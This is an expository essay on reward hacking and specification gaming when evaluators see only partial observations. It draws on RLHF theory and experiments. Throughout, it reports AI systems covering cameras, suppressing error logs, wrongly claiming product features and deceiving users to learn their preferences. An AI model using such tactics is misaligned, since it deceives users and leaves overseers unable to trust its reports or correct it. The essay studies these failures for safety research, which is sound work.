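# What goes wrong when values are judged only on observable states

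## States, observations and scores

Developers train and judge artificial intelligence systems by numerical scores computed from evidence, such as a camera image, a test result, a log file or the impression of a person who reads an answer. What people want, such as a clean room or a program that works, is usually something the evidence shows only indirectly. The evidence is often a good enough guide, but when it isn't, a system can raise its score without improving the world, or while making it worse. Researchers in AI safety study this problem under several overlapping names, such as reward hacking, specification gaming and partial observability, but the same few concepts cover all of them.

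A *state*, *s*, is everything about the world at a moment that could matter, whether or not anyone sees it. The *evaluator* is the person, program or AI model that assigns a score. It receives only an *observation* of the state, O(s), where the *observation function* O determines which observation each state produces. The *true value*, V(s), is how good the state is by the standards of the people the system serves. The *observed score*, U(O(s)), is the number the evaluator computes from the observation alone.

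If two states produce the same observation, so that O(s₁) = O(s₂), then U(O(s₁)) = U(O(s₂)), however much V(s₁) and V(s₂) differ. Two states that differ in value but produce the same observation are therefore *indistinguishable* to that evaluator for any choice of U.

The notation simplifies in two respects. Real observations are often noisy, so O may give a probability for each possible observation; *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it that way and credits the idea to Åström (1965) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). People also care about how a state came about, so V may have to apply to a whole course of events, with the evaluator receiving a sequence of observations.

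A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has seen so far, and *optimisation* is the search for a policy with a higher score. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a reward, and shifts towards whatever brought more of it. This search uses U and has no access to V. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds that separation into a set of tiny test worlds, each with a reward function R that the agent receives and a performance function R* that it never sees. Outside a test world, nobody has R* written down, and it exists only implicitly in what the designer wanted.

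### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, a robot that tidies an office and is rewarded for not seeing any messes. The robot "might simply close its eyes", or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

The numbers here are illustrative, and the original has none. The robot gets 10 points if its camera shows no mess. It loses 3 points for the time and battery used in cleaning, or 1 point for covering the camera. A clean office is worth 10 points to the people who work in it. The evaluator is a program whose only input is whether mess is in view, so a black picture counts as no mess.

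| What the robot does | Office afterwards | Camera shows | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | clean | no mess | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Covers the camera | dirty | no mess | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Does nothing | dirty | mess | 0 | 0 |

A robot that optimises the score covers the camera. It gains 2 points of score over honest work but loses 8 points of true value, and the office would have done better to leave it on its charger. A bigger reward would not help, because both actions collect it. With a reward of 100 instead of 10, cleaning nets 97 and covering nets 99. The robot's choice depends on which action has the smaller deduction. If the deduction for covering the camera were 4, covering would net 6 and cleaning 7, so the robot would clean. The same flawed score can therefore be harmless until the robot finds a way to cover the camera with a smaller deduction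 than cleaning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer one would never find.

Planning ahead matters too, because covering a camera often means giving up some reward now for more later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. There are two boxes, each worth 1 point, so an agent that first parks a box in front of the camera can score twice. Agents that optimised over a longer horizon blocked the camera, while those that optimised only the immediate reward, with a separate approval signal to guide them, did not.

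Two other experiments resemble the robot example in the table. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true score, while the one that carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. A neural network then trained on the sensor's score ended at 23 on the sensor and 0 on the true score. The sensor reads 20 before the agent has done anything, and the trained result comes from a single layout, so the hand-written policies are better evidence that this sensor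 can barely distinguish removing dirt from hiding it.

The other is the tomato-watering world of Leike and colleagues. The agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. One cell contains a bucket, which the agent puts over its head when it steps there. Every plant then looks watered for as long as the agent stays in that cell. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version to language models. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from China, averaged 5.01 on both. The gap is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini deliberately exploited the bucket. The prompts told the models nothing about the goal or the reward, and an agent that stayed in the bucket's cell permanently could have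 collected around 55.

Their training runs on four other tasks give stronger evidence about optimisation. Two of these tasks have a hidden reward that differs from the visible one. In one of these, an agent is supposed to sail laps around a track, but the visible reward is for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so the agent can also earn it by stepping back and forth over one tile. Before training, small Qwen models scored near the minimum on both measures, with no comparable gap between them. After training on the visible reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored about 22 on it but stayed near 0 on the hidden measure, laps completed.

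### Observable to whom?

Whether something is observable depends on who is observing it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a human and an AI assistant separate observations of the same world, and lets the assistant's actions affect what the human observes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the policy sees the full state but the person grading it sees only observations. In its running example, an assistant installs software and can discard the error messages, so that the log the user sees contains no errors. The cleaning robot, by contrast, shares one camera with its evaluator, so once the robot has covered it, neither can see the floor.

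The available evidence also depends on when someone looks. Suppose the robot caps the lens at 14:00, uncaps it at 17:00 after the day's last check, and an auditor investigates on Friday. The robot has access to its own motor commands. The evaluating program received "no mess in view" at every check. The log contains whatever someone chose beforehand to save, perhaps only times and verdicts. The auditor has more evidence than the program had, because she can read the log, inspect the room as it is on Friday and talk to the people who work there. But she can't observe the floor as it was at 15:00. If the log doesn't include motor commands, nothing in it distinguishes that afternoon from one when the robot left the lens uncovered and cleaned the floor.

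There are at least four observation functions here, and one party may easily distinguish two states that another cannot tell apart. A person looking at the actual picture would have noticed that it was black.

### Five failures that look alike from outside

Each of the following can end with a good score even though the people in the office are unhappy. They are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

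The evaluator may misread a partial view. If a robot sweeps dirt behind a cabinet, a person watching through a working camera may conclude that the room is clean. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar problem in an experiment where people trained simulated robots by choosing the better of two short video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. After someone noticed this trick, the researchers dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

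Goods that nobody measures may go neglected. If the camera covers only the attic, the robot cleans the attic and leaves the kitchen filthy. This can happen without anyone holding a false belief about either room. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a house with three rooms and a proxy (a stand-in for the true reward) that credits only the attic. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward gives 1 and 2. For this house, the paper counts the proxy as hackable if and only if there are two sets of rooms that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

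The robot may harm bystanders or damage their property, for example by cleaning every room properly but breaking a vase on the shortest route. This is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require and the score did not measure. It differs from neglect because the vase would not have broken if the robot had stayed idle, whereas a kitchen it neglected would have been just as dirty.

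A truthful record may omit the harm. Suppose the robot throws out a phone that had slipped under a desk, along with the sweet wrappers. The robot logs "14:10, floor cleared, no mess in view", which is accurate but doesn't tell the owner what happened to the phone. The harm is *unrecorded*, so checking the entries for accuracy will not reveal it.

Finally, the agent may alter the signal or the record, by capping the lens or editing the log afterwards. This is called *reward tampering* when the aim is a higher score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, which includes capping the lens. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds another target, the people who train a learned reward model. The purest version is the delusion box, a thought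 experiment in which an agent can rewrite everything it perceives.

The line between gaming a score and tampering with it is less clear than these labels suggest. Osei's agent puts a rug over the dirt, and the robot in the table puts a cover over the lens. The two moves look the same in the notation, because the camera is part of the state and each move reaches a state whose observation is "no mess". But the first changes the office and the second changes the measuring apparatus, so a locked housing around the camera prevents only the second. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they treat tampering as part of that problem. A narrower usage limits *specification gaming* to cases where the scoring machinery stays intact, which is more useful for deciding what to secure.

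### When a score on observations fails

Designers cannot avoid these problems by scoring the world directly. Amodei and colleagues observe that many tasks consist of bringing the outside world into some condition, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception. Scoring can also take too much time or computation. The right standard for an office might be how happy its user would be after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on each training example. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) cites molecular design, where computing a single reward can require a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment. It also gives a small decision problem in which the best policy changes when a proxy replaces the real reward.

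Scores on observations are therefore often unavoidable, so it matters when they fail and how badly. Amodei and colleagues note that in principle there is always some reward, computed from actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. Such a reward uses the history. An evaluator who knows that the robot capped the lens at 14:00 will not treat "no mess in view" at 15:00 as evidence about the floor, and can lower the afternoon's score accordingly. They add that in practice such a reward often involves long and complicated dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. Osei built a small version by adding a penalty for covering dirt or for still holding it at the end. Trained with that penalty and some demonstrations of honest work, the agent stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four units of dirt. But the penalty depends on knowing when the agent covers something,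 and the sensor never supplied that information.

Knowing the policy can also help. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true performance disappears if the person giving feedback knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, because such a person could work out the average result without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, which seems right. Emmons and colleagues have a related result for assistants that interfere with observations, which means choosing an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. Much of the damage, then, comes from evaluators who take an observation at face value or are mistaken about how it arose.

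At the other extreme, when nothing is known about how observations relate to value, no agent can do well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for worlds in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an arbitrary corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. Every such world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true totals over t steps in the two worlds must add up to t. It follows that any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy for its world is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The paper's example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the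 shower and reads the maximum. The robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading it gets for baking cakes is false.

The mirror worlds are far-fetched, and Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising. They use it to urge designers to state their assumptions. A designer might know, for instance, that certain states give accurate readings, and know an upper limit on how many of the others do not. They decline to assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because their own examples violate that assumption: the shower gives the maximum observed reward for little or no real benefit. Similarly, the cleaning robot's score is exactly right when the robot cleans and when it stays idle, but wrong by 10 in the one case that optimisation selects.

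## When the judge sees only part of what happened

An evaluator who cannot see the state can still sensibly score an observation by giving it the average value of the states that produced it in past runs. On those runs, this score has the smallest mean squared error of any score computed from the observation alone. The average score across all those runs also equals the average value of the underlying states.

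Suppose an agent tries to install a program 1,000 times, and a working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one 0. In 100 runs, the log shows an error and the program does not work. The other 900 logs show no errors, and the program works in 810 of those runs, or 90%. In the remaining 90, the installer crashed before writing anything to the log. An evaluator who reads only the log should give 9 points to a log without errors and 0 to a log with an error. The average score is then 8.1, which equals the average true value.

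If the agent trains on this score and learns to discard error messages, all 1,000 logs are empty and the average score rises to 9. The program still works in only 810 runs, so the true value stays at 8.1, and only 81% of empty logs now come from successful runs. An agent that skips the installation also leaves an empty log, so it scores 9 while delivering nothing. The 90% figure described runs under the old policy, which training has replaced. The evaluator could work out a new average only by checking how the new runs turned out, which the log doesn't show.

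### What training on partial views optimises

Lang and colleagues analyse this problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. A person compares pairs of runs and picks the better one, an algorithm infers a reward from many such choices, and reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for that reward. Earlier theorists assumed that the person sees everything, and Lang and colleagues drop that assumption.

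A run is a sequence of states s, and its *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards of those states, possibly with later ones discounted. The person receives only the sequence of observations O(s). From it she forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is a probability for every run s′ that might lie behind what she saw. She then values the run at the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

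In the installation example the belief came from past frequencies, but here it can be any probability distribution, however mistaken. Averaging G over the runs that a policy π produces gives the policy's true performance J(π), and averaging G_obs over the same runs gives its apparent performance J_obs(π).

The person's choices are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she picks the first run with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is its lead in apparent return and β sets how reliably she follows that lead. The standard algorithm assumes she saw the full runs, so it assigns each run its apparent return. If the state determines the observation, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns G_obs up to an additive constant and prefers a policy that maximises J_obs.

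Lang and colleagues split the resulting error in two. A run's *overestimation* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and its *underestimation* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. They use the averages of these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has more overestimation than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
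- *Overjustification*: the policy has less underestimation than the reference, and a lower J.

Overjustification is less familiar, because giving the evaluator a more accurate picture sounds good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting going over last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning. Neither definition refers to what the system intends.

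They prove that a policy optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy optimal for J but not for J_obs. The proof uses the fact that, for every policy, J_obs − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The J_obs-optimal policy has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so this difference is larger for it, and it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

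The assumption of deterministic observations matters only for the claim that RLHF maximises J_obs. The subtraction holds without that assumption, and would hold for any other flawed objective in place of J_obs. The theorem is therefore best read as a classification of what can go wrong. How often the two kinds of optimal policy differ, and how much value is lost when they do, depends on the task.

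### The driver and the verbose log

In the first worked example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. CUDA is worth 10 points if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also append a short instruction that throws away error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further penalty, set here at 1 point. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failed CUDA installation. The person's *suspicion* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she reads such a log.

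| After installing the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With even odds of success and 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. A run with a visible failure totals −4. A run with a hidden failure totals −5, but the person values its ambiguous log at −2, halfway between a run that stopped at 1 and one that failed at −5. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. RLHF would select honest logging only if her suspicion exceeded 5/6, or about 83%.

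Too much suspicion can also lead RLHF to the wrong policy, as the last two columns show. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop. But a very suspicious person values the ambiguous log at −4.4, which is worse than an open failure, so RLHF selects a policy that attempts the installation with logging on. This is overjustification, because the attempt usually fails and is made only to prove that nothing is hidden. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. A hidden attempt looks the same as stopping if it fails and better if it succeeds, so hiding always has a higher apparent value than stopping.

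In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer reports only errors, so success is silent. A verbose option confirms success but produces a long log that the person would rather not read. If stopping after Python is worth 0, a silent success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. When half the attempts succeed, default logging is worth 2 on average and verbose logging 1.5, so default logging is best.

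RLHF never selects default logging, because stopping after Python produces the same silent log with no risk of an error message. If the person seeing a silent log thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is installed, stopping looks worth 4.5 and default logging only 1.75, so the agent skips the rest of the work. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, stopping looks worth 0.5, default logging −0.25 and verbose logging 1.5, so the agent chooses verbose logging. The agent's choice switches between stopping and verbose logging at 30%.

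Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on simulated choices for a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned policies switched exactly where the algebra predicts, and in the NumPy example, they did so in all but four cases.

### If designers knew exactly what the evaluator believes

These failures occur partly because the algorithm treats the person as if she had seen everything. A better algorithm could take her beliefs into account. If she praises an ambiguous, empty log because she believes it means success, the algorithm can credit success rather than the empty log.

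A second theorem shows that even if the designers know B exactly and have unlimited comparisons, her choices determine G only up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the values of runs that averages to zero under her belief for each observation, and such a change alters none of her choices. The set im Γ contains the values that can arise from adding up rewards for single states. Adding a change that belongs to both sets to G gives a legitimate alternative account of what she wants, and no comparison she could make would rule it out.

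The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The judge's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she considers them equally likely, the algorithm could add 100 points to success with suppression and subtract 100 from success without it, without changing any predicted choice. A system trained on those altered values would suppress error messages every time.

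In the NumPy example, the ambiguity vanishes even though two runs still produce the same silent log. Feedback on runs with unambiguous logs determines the total value of the states that make up "install Python, then stop". Given that total, the judge's valuation of the silent log determines the value of the quiet NumPy installation. Feedback can therefore determine the value of each of two runs she can't tell apart, provided that their parts also appear in runs she can tell apart and that value is a sum over states. If value also depends on how the parts combine, it can't be inferred this way.

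Lang and colleagues tested the corrected algorithm in four settings: the two in the table, and the NumPy example at 90% and at 10% trust. The simulated person's beliefs and choice probabilities were known exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four settings, and the corrected version chose the best action in three. The corrected version failed in the CUDA case with even odds, where it still hid errors, as the ambiguity allows. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the correct answer there to luck. The theory therefore predicts only the two NumPy successes, in a world with 28 pairs of runs to compare.

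A small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, the corrected algorithm may infer values whose best policy is worse than the policy that simply maximises J_obs.

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of machine states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead uses beliefs about *features*, such as "the ball was grasped". The evaluator values a run by adding up the worth of each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. If she approves of the robot hand in OpenAI's experiment because she thinks it is holding the ball, the algorithm should reward holding the ball. The approach also covers an evaluator who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, such as someone reading a proof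 that is too hard for them.

The ambiguity disappears here if her beliefs about the available observations span all the combinations of features that can occur. For example, if every report she reads leaves her equally convinced that a room is tidy and that it is safe, her ratings show only the combined value of tidiness and safety. Lang and Forré also show that designers need not know her exact list of features. Designers can use a richer model, as long as it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback compatible with her real beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

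A related problem arises when the learning system itself sees only part of the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proposes that the reward model should then score a running estimate of the hidden state, which includes information from the history that a single observation lacks.

### Evidence from trained language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what was for some time the best-known experiment with real evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge output from before and after RLHF, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. The 35 people who judged the answers had the full story, and the 10 students who judged the programs could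 run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward trained on similar judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more, so they were not simply putting in less effort. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote.

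Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story experiments and found the setup much less ordinary than it had seemed. The reward model had never received the stories. The model being trained received only the opening of each one, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. The critics reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50%. When they removed the full text again, accuracy was again near chance, but it did not decline as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step had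 therefore already removed part of the original effect.

The original authors replied, in a response printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. This reasonably defends the experiment as a study of badly informed judges. It gives less support to the claim that standard training produces the effect, and it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story as well. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The programming result is the stronger half of the original work. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect there.

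Later experiments come closer to the situation in the theory, because the system has facts that the user lacks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built an online shop where a chatbot can read a table of product features that the customer cannot see. The customer's true utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on price. When the chatbot was trained on customer satisfaction at the end of the chat, ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

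The researchers then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, such as whether the television supported the resolution the customer wanted. Ratings and utility now rose together. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so overselling no longer earns a better rating. A language model played both the customer and the judge during training, but in a later study, human participants also had higher utility and satisfaction with the version trained on outcomes.

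In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers measured what chatbots from this work claimed. Before RLHF, an 8-billion-parameter model said that a product had the desired feature in 11.8% of the cases where its table showed that the product lacked it. After RLHF, it did so in 67.9% of them. Where the table left the feature unspecified, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's statements now depended less on the facts, though its own probability estimates suggest that it had not become much more confused about them. This is a clear case of deceptive inflation, though in small models trained with RLHF purely for immediate satisfaction.

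An AI evaluator can have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model answers questions about each response, and its answers set the reward, with no correct solutions to compare against. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed when the researchers kept training well past that point, even as the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for Lang and colleagues' proposal to mix a few fully informed judgements, which are hard to obtain, with many that are easier to get. The proposal works only where someone can obtain the correct answer, even if doing so takes effort.

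### How much depends on the model of the person

Lang and colleagues concede that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. They consider the assumption generous, since a person who also misjudges her own preferences would presumably make matters worse. This seems right for the first theorem, because its arithmetic would apply to whatever flawed objective her feedback taught. The second theorem depends more heavily on the assumption, because it uses the exact form of her choices to calculate how much she values each log from how often she prefers one to the other. If she picks the longer log out of habit, the algorithm will treat that habit as part of what she values.

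The assumption of known beliefs is harder to defend. When a person approves an empty log, we can't tell from her approval whether she believes the installation worked or suspects it failed and doesn't much mind. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an algorithm cannot learn both how someone makes choices and what they value from the choices alone, without further assumptions. Information about beliefs has to come from another source, and beliefs differ from person to person.

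Belief models would also have to cover observations that don't exist yet. After training, the language model in Wen and colleagues' study argued for its answers to questions about stories in a new style, and the human judges accepted many more wrong answers. A belief model fitted to the earlier arguments would have had to predict how convincing the new ones would be. The formal model leaves this problem out, because its observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent chooses to say about it. But a customer talking to a sales chatbot can observe little besides what the chatbot says. One way around the problem is to ask the system what it knows, an approach called *eliciting latent knowledge*, but then someone has to establish that its answers are honest.

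### When withholding information helps

In the cases so far, hiding something from the evaluator raised a score but left her worse off. Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that fully shares the person's goals, though at the start only she knows exactly what they are. Their first example reverses the CUDA case. Logging is off, an installation has a 50% chance of working, and the person must decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if it worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log she should not run the experiment, because she would lose half a point on average. A log lets her run it only when the installation worked, for an average gain of half a point. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures.

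But an assistant that shares her goals may still hide some things from her. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which will work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones will work but can only remove entries from the list, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. Each removal by itself leaves her less informed about what is available. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere with what she observes, though its individual actions may.

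They also show that an assistant never needs this kind of removal if it knows nothing beyond what the person observes, or if it can send her messages freely. They doubt that the second condition often holds in full, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

Another reason for withholding information is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two options for a command. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact value, while a short summary shows only which option is better, so a user who reads the summary values that option at its average, 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she errs more often when the gap in value between the options is small. She gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The benefit is slight and depends on this model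 of human error.

In the third, more troubling case, an assistant is trying to learn whether a user prefers machines built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but only ordinary ones are available. It falsely offers her both kinds to see which she picks. If she always picks whatever looks best at the moment, this deception can be the assistant's best policy, because learning her preference helps it make better choices for her later. The assistant doesn't need to deceive her if the two can communicate freely in both directions.

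Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated game with five products. The person sees one attribute of each product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also loses what she knew about it. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and in effect made the choice for her.

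A missing line in a log is therefore weak evidence about an assistant's aims, because an evaluator who sees only the log cannot tell whether the assistant concealed a failure or filtered out a distraction. Penalising every omission would not solve this problem, because it would also favour the verbose log that the NumPy user did not want. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they withhold something and let the user override it. For the list of versions, the assistant would need only one extra line to say that it has left out incompatible entries and how to display them.

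## What happens to things the score leaves out

An unmeasured good may be neglected, as when a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic ignores the kitchen. But measured and unmeasured goods often draw on the same time, money or attention, so increasing one reduces the other.

Suppose a help desk has 8 units of effort to divide between closing tickets quickly (x) and solving people's problems properly (y). The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less than the one before. The evaluator measures only how quickly tickets are closed, so the score is √x.

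| Effort on x | Effort on y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

From the first row to the second, score and value rise together, and an evaluator who checked at that stage would conclude that the score works. Past the even split, the score keeps rising but the value falls. The first unit of effort moved past that point raises the score by 0.24 and lowers the value by only 0.03. The last unit raises the score by 0.18 and lowers the value by 0.82. An optimiser still moves that last unit, because the score has no term for y. In total, the score rises from 2 to 2.83 and the value falls from 4 to 2.83.

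### When the loss has no floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this pattern into a theorem. Their premises are:

- The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and her utility U rises with every one of them.
- The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each one it includes.
- All the attributes share a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the constraint binds, more of one thing means less of another.
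- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest level that the constraint allows, or for ever if there is no such level.

If the state stops changing under these premises, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would still be changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is unsurprising and may not even be bad, since the lower bound might be quite acceptable.

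For utility to fall below any given level, two more conditions must hold. First, the lower bound of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Without the second condition, a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while utility kept returning to a fixed level or better.

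The second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility it adds per unit of the shared constraint it uses up. The condition holds if U and C are both sums over attributes, the slope of C in each attribute stays above some positive number, and each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero.

In the help desk example, the value can't fall without limit, because nobody can spend less than zero effort. But trust and savings can go below zero. If the value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y still equal to 8 and y allowed to be negative, the even split is worth 1.96. Moving to x = 12 and y = −4 lowers the value to −52.6, while the score, 1 − e^(−x), rises from 0.98 to just under 1. If the value were x + y, every split would be worth 8 and the incomplete score would do no harm.

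The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, utility eventually falls below where it started. The loss is smaller than one would expect from the theorem. Optimising revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. A feed that began with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being started at a utility of 16. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Pushing diversity below zero would not help the system here, because its square would still count towards the limit of 100.

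One reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 roughly summarised the theorem as the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. This summary identifies the assumption about lower bounds but omits the explanation of why the agent moves toward the bad region. The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded doubts about how far the result applies to real settings. These doubts are harder to answer because it is unclear what the lower bound of community well-being would be.

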